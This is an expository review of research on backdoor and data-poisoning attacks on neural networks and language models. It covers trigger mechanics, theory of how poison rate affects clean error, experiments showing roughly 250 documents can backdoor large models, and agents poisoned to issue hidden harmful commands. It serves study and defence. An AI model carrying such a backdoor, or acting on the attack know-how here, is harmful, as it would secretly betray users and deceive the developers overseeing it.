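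Two later studies examined the internal workings of these models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43 mean that the two sets shared three to six heads. Models of this size have hundreds of heads, so two sets of ten would rarely share even one by chance. The backdoor therefore largely reuses components that the model has for ordinary text.

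The reuse is only partial. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces one trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the signal to switch to French lies along a direction at right angles to the one that normally encodes language, and simple classifiers of the internal state still identify the text as English. Only the final layer processes it like natural French. A backdoor can thus rely first on an otherwise unused direction and then on an ordinary feature. Both studies examined fully trained models, so they don't show when either part formed during training.

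Clarke and colleagues provide the clearest behavioural evidence that language models treat a trigger as a feature. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for one mentioned the name Michael. After this training, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests mentioned other names or no name, the model answered in German for 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

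They explain this with a regression model. Suppose that every poisoned example contains a task feature of size 1 and a trigger feature of size 0.5. In the minimum-norm fit, the task accounts for 80% of the trait and the trigger for 20%, so a question on another subject with the trigger gets a response of only 0.2. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, shifts the whole effect to the trigger and raises the response to 1. As in the digit experiment, clean data made the backdoor stronger instead of confining it.

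Later training can also undo what a model has learned about a trigger. When Souly and colleagues placed the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. Clean data could not do this in the linear model, because training on them does not change a weight in a direction they don't use. In the real model, the clean data probably did use the trigger's direction to some extent, as the shared attention heads also suggest.

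### Poison that behaves like noise and poison that behaves like a feature

Poison behaves like noise when its examples share no feature that predicts the attacker's label. This is true of scattered wrong labels, and probably of a single mislabelled target, since no other example pushes the model in the same direction. Models should usually fit such poison late, one example at a time.

A recognisable trigger that always appears with the same label behaves like a feature, and with enough examples the model often learns it before the real task. A trigger that varies from image to image is harder to classify as a feature or as noise. Wu and colleagues found that small changes to the parameters sharply increased the loss on poisoned images for several attacks with varying triggers, but had fairly little effect for most of the fixed triggers they examined. The BadNets patch was again an exception,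 because it is fixed but its loss was sensitive, so sensitivity to parameter changes is not a reliable sign of noise.

Late learning is not a dependable sign either. In one study, the model learned the BadNets patch later than the clean task, but the patch still worked on new images. Trying the trigger on inputs outside the training set is a better test than looking at the order of learning.

Early stopping may help little even when the model learns the backdoor late. When Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 for 10 epochs instead of 50 at a 5% poison rate, the attack success rate fell only from 81% to 72%, and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

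## How much poison raises the error on clean data

In the experiments so far, backdoors usually lowered accuracy on clean data by anywhere from no measurable amount to a percentage point or two. Two theories from 2026 offer ways to calculate this effect, one for linear classifiers with a trigger and the other for the pretraining of language models.

### A trigger of adjustable strength

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* analyses linear classifiers for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred at μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. The attacker takes examples from class −1 that make up a share ε of the training set, adds a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction v, and relabels them +1. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the model never has enough data to determine every weight exactly.

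Two numbers describe the trained weights θ. The clean alignment, μ · θ, is the average score of a clean input from class +1. The trigger alignment, v · θ, is the amount that one unit of trigger adds to any input's score. For least squares with a ridge penalty and a trigger at right angles to μ, their expected values are

clean alignment = s · (1 − 2ε + ε(1 − ε)tα²) / N,

trigger alignment = εtα · (1 + 2(1 − ε)s) / N,

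with N = 1 + s + εt(1 + (1 − ε)s)α².

Here s measures how clearly the two classes differ, and t measures how freely training can change the weight along the trigger. If clean data have variance σ² in the trigger's direction, t equals τ/(λ + τσ²), where λ is the penalty and τ is a correction between 0 and 1 for the number of features per example. Low-variance directions suit the attacker because t is higher when σ² is lower.

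The table uses a poison rate of 5%, with s = 4 and t = 1. The strength of the trigger in the training data varies, but the attacker always uses a trigger of strength 5 on the finished model. An attacker can exaggerate the trigger in the training data, but a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, can only be so large.

| Training trigger strength | Clean alignment | Trigger alignment | Average score of a triggered class −1 input |
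|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.20 | +0.22 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.06 | −0.50 |

A positive score in the last column means the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. Without poison, the clean alignment would be 0.80.

Clean performance improves as the training trigger gets stronger. At strength 0, the poisoned examples are mislabelled members of class −1, and each one cancels a correctly labelled example, which accounts for the factor 1 − 2ε. As in the 100-point example, a weight on the trigger reduces this conflict, and a stronger trigger reduces it further. In the limit, the model learns what it would have learned from the clean 95% of the data alone.

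The same process eventually weakens the attack. To fit a poisoned example, the model has to raise the example's score from about −0.8 to +1. A training trigger of strength 30 does this with a weight of only 0.06, so a test trigger of strength 5 adds just 0.3 to the score. The paper proves that the trigger alignment also peaks and then declines under the logistic loss, which is more common in classification.

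The peak is at a strength of roughly 1/√(εt), which is about 4.6 in the example but about 790 at a poison rate of 1.6 in a million. An attacker is therefore unlikely to make the training trigger too strong when the poison rate is very low.

A higher poison rate always lowers the clean alignment. At low rates, the relative loss is about 2ε for a weak trigger and ε/(1 + s) for a very strong one, which is ten times less in this example. More poison raises the trigger alignment if the trigger is weak, but can lower it slightly if the trigger is strong. With a strong trigger, the model already fits the poison, and extra poisoned examples mainly weaken the clean rule, so a smaller trigger alignment is enough to override it.

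### From alignment to accuracy

A lower clean alignment does not automatically mean more mistakes. Halving every weight in a linear classifier halves every score but changes no answers. Clean accuracy depends on the ratio of the clean alignment to the spread of the scores, whose variance is the sum of three parts:

variance of scores = clean part + trigger part + noise floor.

The clean part grows with the square of the clean alignment. If there were no noise floor and the trigger part were negligible, the alignment would cancel out of the ratio and accuracy would stay the same. The noise floor comes from random errors in the weights of all the other features. It grows with the number of features per example and is missing from analyses that assume unlimited data. When poison shrinks the clean alignment, the noise becomes relatively larger and the model makes more mistakes.

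In the paper's calculation for a classifier of CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars with 0.32 features per training image, the clean part makes up 80% of the variance, the noise floor nearly 20%, and the trigger less than half a percent. If the noise floor stays the same, a 1% loss of alignment lowers the ratio by only 0.2%. Poisoning 5% of the training examples with a very weak trigger and wrong labels reduces the alignment by 10% and the ratio by about 2%. A classifier with an accuracy of 80% would then lose about half a percentage point.

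Extra features give the attacker unused directions in which to hide poison, but in this model they also add noise, which makes damage to the clean rule more visible. The formulas still apply when there are more features than examples, although the ridge penalty keeps the model from fitting every label exactly.

### Checks on images

The researchers tested the predictions on about 9,600 training images of airplanes and cars, 5% of them poisoned. They varied the strength of the training trigger, a small patch in one corner, and kept the test trigger fixed. They repeated the experiment on artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances as the images. Over 25 repetitions, logistic regression performed much the same on both kinds of data and closely matched the theory. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while attack success rose and then fell.

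ResNet-18, a deep network to which the proofs do not apply, showed the same pattern over 25 random splits of the data. The researchers then replaced the patch with each of 20 directions in which the photographs vary by different amounts, and the attack worked best in directions with little variation. These tests support the general picture at a poison rate of 5%, but the researchers did not test the far lower rates that matter for models trained on web data.

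### When a larger trigger always helps

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* shows that a larger trigger helps the attacker achieve both good predictions on clean data and success on triggered data. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above because the paper uses the same trigger in training and testing. In the linear example, when the two triggers match, the average score of a triggered input rises from 0.22 at strength 5 to 0.70 at strength 10 and 0.96 at strength 30.

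The paper proves bounds that do not depend on a particular type of model. Let R be the model's expected error on the poisoned mixture it was trained to predict. Let h be the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger. For squared error in the predicted probabilities, and a trigger that is long enough compared with the gap between the classes,

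error on clean data ≤ (R + Ch)/(1 − ε),

error on triggered data ≤ (R + Ch)/ε,

where C is a constant. For Gaussian data, h is about 4.6% if the trigger is eight standard deviations long, and about 0.006% if it is sixteen. A long trigger moves the poisoned examples away from the clean ones, so the model can treat the two groups differently.

A low poison rate ε barely affects the bound for clean data but greatly weakens the bound for triggered data, which contains the factor 1/ε. At a rate of 1.6 in a million, that factor is 625,000. An attack at this rate may still succeed, but the bound cannot guarantee it.

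A lower bound on the clean error contains the term ε²g², where g measures the density of the clean data at a trigger's length from the class average. ε is squared because the share of poisoned examples among the training examples near a given clean input is proportional to ε. The poisoned examples shift the predicted probability by an amount similar to that share, and squared error squares the shift.

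### Why a smooth loss suggests a square law

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a similar square law for a much wider class of models. The derivation assumes that training minimises a smooth loss and that the clean-trained model minimises both the clean training loss and the clean test loss. Adding a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Because the gradient of the clean test loss is zero at its minimum, this shift raises the loss only in proportion to ε². Cutting the poison rate to a tenth therefore cuts the increase in clean test loss to a hundredth.

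The proof requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction, which rules out unused directions. A model with one parameter, θ, shows why this matters. Let the clean loss be ½hθ², where h is its curvature, and the poison loss ½(θ − 1)². The clean rule is θ = 0 and the attacker's rule is θ = 1. Training on the mixture gives

θ = ε / ((1 − ε)h + ε).

The table shows the result for a poison rate of 1%.

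| Curvature of the clean loss | Learned θ | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0013 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

The clean loss barely rises in the steep direction because the model hardly learns the attacker's rule. It rises just as little in the very flat direction, where the model learns the rule almost completely but the clean loss barely depends on θ. The increase is largest in between, where the curvature is about as large as the poison rate. If the poison rate falls to 0.1%, the increase in the steep direction shrinks by a factor of 100, but the largest increase over all possible curvatures shrinks by only a factor of 10 because it now occurs in a flatter direction. A model with directions of every degree of flatness can therefore depart from the square law over a wide range of poison rates.

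### Fractional powers in pretraining

Halder and colleagues compared the law with real training runs. They pretrained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same design and training schedule. The poisoned texts were short chats in which a fixed trigger preceded either random characters or French text. The researchers measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, but did not measure attack success. Perplexity is a standard score for text prediction, equal to the exponential of the average loss per token.

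Over the poison rates they tested, the rise Δ roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

but the exponent a was not 2, and it changed during training. It started near 1. In the larger models it then rose above 1, while in the smaller ones it fell towards 0. At the end of training, the exponent and the constant C were both higher for larger models.

The exponent is 1 when the clean-trained model is not at the minimum of the test loss, because a small step then changes the loss in proportion to its length. The model is away from the minimum whenever training stops early or the training data differ somewhat from the test data. The linear classifier is also away from it because its weights are noisy, so any loss of alignment directly lowers accuracy.

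For other exponents, Halder and colleagues point to flat directions. Training for a time T mainly learns directions in which the curvature is well above 1/T. As training continues, it reaches flatter ones. The part of the clean task that is still unlearned shrinks like T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows like T^γ, because a weak pull can move the parameters a long way in a flat direction. If the slope effects are small, the rise in clean loss is roughly

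ε · c₁T^(γ − β) + ε² · c₂T^(2γ),

for some constants c₁ and c₂. When the training time is such that the two terms are equal, the rise is proportional to εᵃ with a = 2β/(β + γ).

This explanation requires a "heavy tail" of very flat directions. The researchers found signs of one in a model with 168 million parameters. The share of directions with a curvature below x was roughly proportional to x^0.33, so about a tenth of the directions below a given threshold were also below one 1,000 times smaller. With this measurement and the researchers' default values for the quantities they did not measure, their formula gives an exponent of about 1.14.

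The formula's link to the training runs is less well supported than its mathematics. The time at which the two terms are equal depends on the poison rate, whereas the fitted curves compare different poison rates at the same training time. At a fixed time, the formula is a linear term plus a quadratic one. Over a limited range of poison rates, this sum can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, but not below 1. The formula therefore fits the larger models better than the smaller ones, whose exponents need another explanation. Halder and colleagues describe the connection to language models as a set of modelling assumptions that still need support.

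### Isolated damage and diluted damage

They also solved a simpler regression model exactly. Each of the D training examples carries information about only one of P coordinates. Some clean examples have extremely large values, so the method clips values above a threshold to limit their influence. The attacker chooses wrong labels that stay just within this threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the clean signal but lets each poisoned example do more damage.

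If D is much larger than P, every coordinate receives many clean examples and a little poison. The poison shifts each coordinate by an amount proportional to ε, so the squared error is proportional to ε². If D and P are of similar size, most coordinates receive no poison, but a fraction proportional to ε receive a poisoned example and too few clean ones to outweigh it. Each of these coordinates has a large error, so the total error is proportional to ε.

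Choosing the best threshold changes both exponents. If the probability of a value above u falls like u^(−q), the exponent is 2 − 2/q with plentiful data and q/(q + 2) with scarce data. For q = 2, these are 1 and 0.5, and simulations matched both. As q grows, which means the tail gets lighter, the exponents approach 2 and 1.

In the scarce-data case, as in the spike account, poison does severe damage in a few places and none elsewhere. Like spikes in the tempered regime, this damage adds an average error that shrinks only in proportion to the number of bad examples, or even more slowly if the data have a heavy tail. Damage spread thinly over shared parameters can shrink much faster, so localized damage does not necessarily add less error on average.

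The order of the limits also matters for extrapolation. Halder and colleagues expect their pretraining law to hold only while the poison rate is above roughly the ratio of effective parameters to effective examples. Below that, the scarce-data exponent could apply instead, and the increase in error on clean data would fall more slowly than one would expect from the measured curves.

### A poison rate of 1.6 in a million

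Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, or about 0.00016% of its training tokens. At that rate, the predicted rise in perplexity depends heavily on which exponent applies. The table gives the relative rise for two choices of the unknown constant. The last column assumes, for illustration, that poisoning 1% of the data would raise perplexity by 1%.

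| Exponent | Where it comes from | Rise if C = 1 | Rise if 1% poison costs 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Smooth loss, no flat directions | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.14 | Heavy-tail formula, default values | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | Early training | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | Regression model, scarce data, q = 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

These figures are extrapolations, because Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do in order to measure general degradation. Their random characters and French text may also affect a model differently from poison designed for a particular backdoor. An exponent near 0, as in their smaller models, cannot hold down to a poison rate of zero, because without poison there is no damage.

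A developer could notice the rise only if it stood out from the ordinary variation between training runs. For changes this small, a relative rise in perplexity is almost equal to the rise in loss, so the two can be compared directly. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model five times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0027. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on much less data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of text and found standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003, depending on the training settings.

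With C = 1, the square law gives a rise about 80 million times smaller than the lowest of these values, and the linear law gives one about 130 times smaller. For the linear law to match that value, C would have to be about 130, and poisoning 1% of the data would then more than double the perplexity.

The rise in error could be visible only under the square-root law, where it is 0.0013. That would stand out where runs differ by 0.0002, but not where they differ by 0.0027. At the larger variation, a developer would need about 37 poisoned and 37 clean runs for the difference between their averages to reach two standard errors. A developer who trains a large model once has no clean run to compare it with.

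Benchmark scores are no more sensitive. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary runs that differed only in random seed averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

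## Poisoning experiments on language models: number or share of documents

At a poison rate of 1.6 in a million, the damage to the model's performance on ordinary text is probably too small to measure. In the largest experiments so far, the trigger still worked well at that rate, because its strength depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model was trained on and hardly at all on their share of the data.

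### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget, so the larger models also trained on more clean text. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

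The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary pieces of text and compared the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without the trigger. A perplexity increase of more than 50 already means the text is visibly garbled.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The table shows the 250-document runs on the usual amount of text. The perplexity figures are approximate late-training values read from charts published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study.

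| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model responded least to the poison, although its poison rate was 22 times that of the largest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the poison rate decided the outcome. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the trigger even though its training data contained, on average, only one poisoned document per billion tokens.

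The timing of the trigger's effect also depends on the number of poisoned documents the model has read. In the 250-document runs, the trigger had almost no effect for roughly the first half of training, then its effect rose steeply. In the 500-document runs, the rise began after only 20 to 25% of training. In both cases, the two largest models had read between 100 and 150 poisoned documents when the rise began. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have ended just short of the number needed.

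### More clean data, or a better learner?

When models of different sizes are compared, the larger ones are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. These two effects could cancel and make the required number of poisoned documents look constant.

The runs on half and double the usual amount of text avoid this problem because they keep the model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model began to respond after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the range was about 100 to 200. This is good evidence that the amount of clean data hardly matters, but the runs cover only a fourfold range.

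A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that makes it switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. The researchers also poisoned three versions of the model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training steps. All three learned the backdoor after about four steps on purely poisoned data, so their earlier training on clean text did not protect them.

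Concentrating poisoned examples in a few training steps made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. That number isn't constant either, since four updates were enough when each contained about 1,000 poisoned examples. In a large web corpus, poisoned documents would rarely share a training step, so the number of poisoned documents would nearly equal the number of updates containing them.

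The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data more widely. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share of poisoned examples needed therefore fell from several percent to less than 0.1% as the data set grew.

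For the Llama experiments, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵐ),

where n is the total number of examples and m is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for m shows that a hundredfold increase in n, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the required count by ln(ln 100,000 / ln 1,000) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4 examples. The increase is the same for any target success rate the formula can reach. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger data sets. It does show why their title has "near-constant" in it.

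The number of poisoned examples needed depends much more on the training settings, so the figure of 250 is not universal. Lowering GPT-3.5-Turbo's learning rate (the size of each update) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90.

These results suggest that larger training sets are worse for the defender. Adding clean text to a fixed number of poisoned documents barely weakens the trigger, but it lowers the poison rate. In the pretraining runs of Halder and colleagues, the damage to clean perplexity generally fell with that rate, so the test score gives less evidence of a backdoor that still works.

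### A narrow trigger that fades slowly

Souly and colleagues also tested triggers that resembled the real one. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with these lookalikes on which the model behaves normally. One Llama model that they examined closely had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, refused all of those without it, and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

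In Pythia, a short burst of training on only poisoned data left the model's normal behaviour intact when the trigger was absent, but somewhat reduced near-trigger accuracy. Further training on clean text quickly restored that accuracy. The clean data thus made the backdoor more precise and harder to set off by accident.

Poisoning had little effect on benchmark scores. On eight standard tests, the poisoned Pythia model scored between 1.0 percentage points lower and 0.6 points higher than the clean one. The fine-tuned Llama model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but this drop came from fine-tuning on narrow data, since fine-tuning on the same number of unpoisoned examples lowered the score to 50%.

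Continued pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German-switching backdoor. In one experiment, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The speed also depended on how the poison had been distributed in training, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. Training on examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour weakens it much faster. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers brought its attack success rate below 30%.

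Forgetting should limit how thinly an attacker can spread the poisoned documents. If clean training erases a little of the backdoor between one poisoned document and the next, the effect should never build up when the documents are far enough apart. Nothing in the pretraining runs suggests that a billion tokens is too far apart, but it is unknown whether ten or a hundred billion would be.

### Agents poisoned only in pretraining

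Souly and colleagues measured two simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, without putting the pretrained models through the full training of a finished product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. The three stages of this training were imitation of good examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

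The attacker wanted the finished agent to issue a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, while the other was an unusual string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Unusual string, at least once in 32 tries |
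|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues use the 32-try figure as their main measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure is closer to the attack success rate used elsewhere. Both figures are averages over runs that varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the natural trigger, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

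Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. As finished agents, the poisoned models got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent, and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. On matching prompts without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses.

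All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents varied. The table shows that larger models were easier to poison in this setting, but it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

### Weak results with less poison

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to roughly 500,000 documents here, or 2,000 times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each. These are the results for the unusual string in the finished agents.

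| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
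| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |

The natural trigger did no better. It never worked with 250 poisoned documents at any of the three sizes, or with 2,500 in the two smaller finished agents, the only ones tested.

The three runs with 50,000 documents did not give similar results, as they should have if only the number of poisoned documents mattered. Nor did success fall steadily from the first row to the third, as it should have if only the poisoning rate mattered. But model size also varied, and single runs are unreliable here. At the 0.1% rate, success for the same trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three otherwise identical runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

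The failure with 250 documents is easier to interpret, although the number of documents is not directly comparable with that in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while those in the agent experiments had about 200. However, 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more tokens than 250 of the longer ones, and they still had almost no effect.

It is less clear whether the agents never learned the behaviour or learned it and then lost it in the clean training. The success rate right after pretraining doesn't show which happened, since it was only 0.2% even in a run that later reached 20%. The rate was that low because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

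A few hundred documents are enough to teach a model some simple behaviours, but there is no evidence that they are enough for a complex action that has to survive further training. Anthropic's account of the earlier study leaves open whether its result holds for more complex behaviours and for larger models. The agent experiments suggest that it does not hold for more complex behaviours, at least in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

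### The required count varies with the attack

A harder behaviour can take more poisoned examples to teach, but success can still depend on their number rather than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to take an extra, harmful action when a trigger was present and not mention that action in its reply. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

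Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same mixture of data ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Their training losses differed by no more than 0.007, so watching the loss would not have warned a developer of the attack.

In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the harmful behaviour, but their share of the data affected how often the behaviour appeared without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models took the harmful action on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

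Clarke and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on clean data. Their backdoor was meant to make the model answer in German. With 30,000 number lists in total, it worked best when 30% were poisoned, succeeding on 58.7% of triggered prompts. It never worked when all the lists were poisoned. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones produced at most 4% German answers.

In the Llama experiments, the data contained a harmful request without the trigger and with a refusal for every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer. The clean data that Souly and colleagues varied were harmless requests, which are less related to the planted behaviour. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore stay constant only if the model also sees enough similar examples without the trigger.

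Even when the number of poisoned examples and the clean data are fixed, the choice of poisoned examples can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), attack success in Llama-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples the attacker used. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, using the same model, trigger and poisoning rate, and attack success was 92.7% with one and 3.2% with the other. Experiments with randomly chosen poison may therefore overstate how many examples a careful attacker needs.

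Larger models don't seem to need more poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A reliable backdoor required about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks on a model's general disposition depend on the share of training data that is poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from pretraining in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one company over a rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With the poisoned share fixed, the shift before fine-tuning was roughly the same at every model size, although the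 largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Because model size also varied, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of poison.

The unused-directions account could explain the difference. A preference that applies without a trigger must affect the model's behavior on ordinary inputs, where clean training text also influences that behavior. In the linear example, the required number of poisoned examples grew with the training set once clean data varied along the attacker's direction.

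### Testing the three accounts

Narrow spikes explain these results poorly. They would account for the dependence on the number of poisoned documents, but the triggers also worked in texts that the models had never seen. In the agent experiments, after the first stage of clean training, the natural trigger succeeded on 92.2% of prompts when its exact form had appeared in the poison and on 92.0% when it had not. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts that never occurred in the training data, using less than 0.005% of the tokens. A spike would have had no training example to fit at the secret prompt.

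The near-trigger results show that the response is confined to a small set of inputs, but only with respect to the trigger. The rest of the text can be almost anything. These results are therefore not good evidence for spikes, which should be narrow in every respect.

The easy-feature account explains the timing well, except that the trigger is not an early feature. Li and Liu's formula for a small image network implies that a model needs a fixed amount of exposure to the trigger, and Souly and colleagues observed nearly that. At such low poisoning rates, however, the exposure takes a long time to accumulate, and a model that learns the trigger halfway through pretraining has already learned a great deal of ordinary language.

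The unused-directions account also predicts a constant count. The slow fading under clean training counts against the strictest form of this account, in which clean data never use the trigger's direction. A direction that clean text uses very little would fit both observations, provided the poison still outweighs the small effect of the clean data.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when clean data vary in every direction. As the poison rate π falls, the attacker needs a stronger trigger to keep the same success rate. The required strength grows like π^(−1/2) in a linear model, but only like π^(−1/4) if the model can also learn a new feature that responds to the square of the trigger.

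The poison rate fell by a factor of 22 between the smallest and largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To keep the same effect, the linear rule would require a trigger 4.7 times as strong, and the rule with feature learning would require one 2.2 times as strong. The researchers used the same trigger throughout, and its effect did not weaken. Feature learning therefore explains only part of this result in the theory, and something else must explain the rest, which could be a nearly unused direction or the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it does not account for the number of poisoned documents, only their rate.

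### Why the capacity bound is not refuted

One prediction from Manoj and Blum's theorem seems to have failed. The number of poisoned examples that the theorem gives as sufficient grows with the VC dimension of the model class, which for neural networks usually grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The bound should then be about 22 times as high for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 600 million, yet 250 documents were enough for both.

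The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Above that number, an attack that meets the theorem's conditions is guaranteed to succeed, but an attack may also succeed with fewer. Success with the same smaller number on training sets of different sizes is therefore consistent with the theorem. Only an attack that met all the conditions, used at least the stated number of poisoned examples and still failed would refute it.

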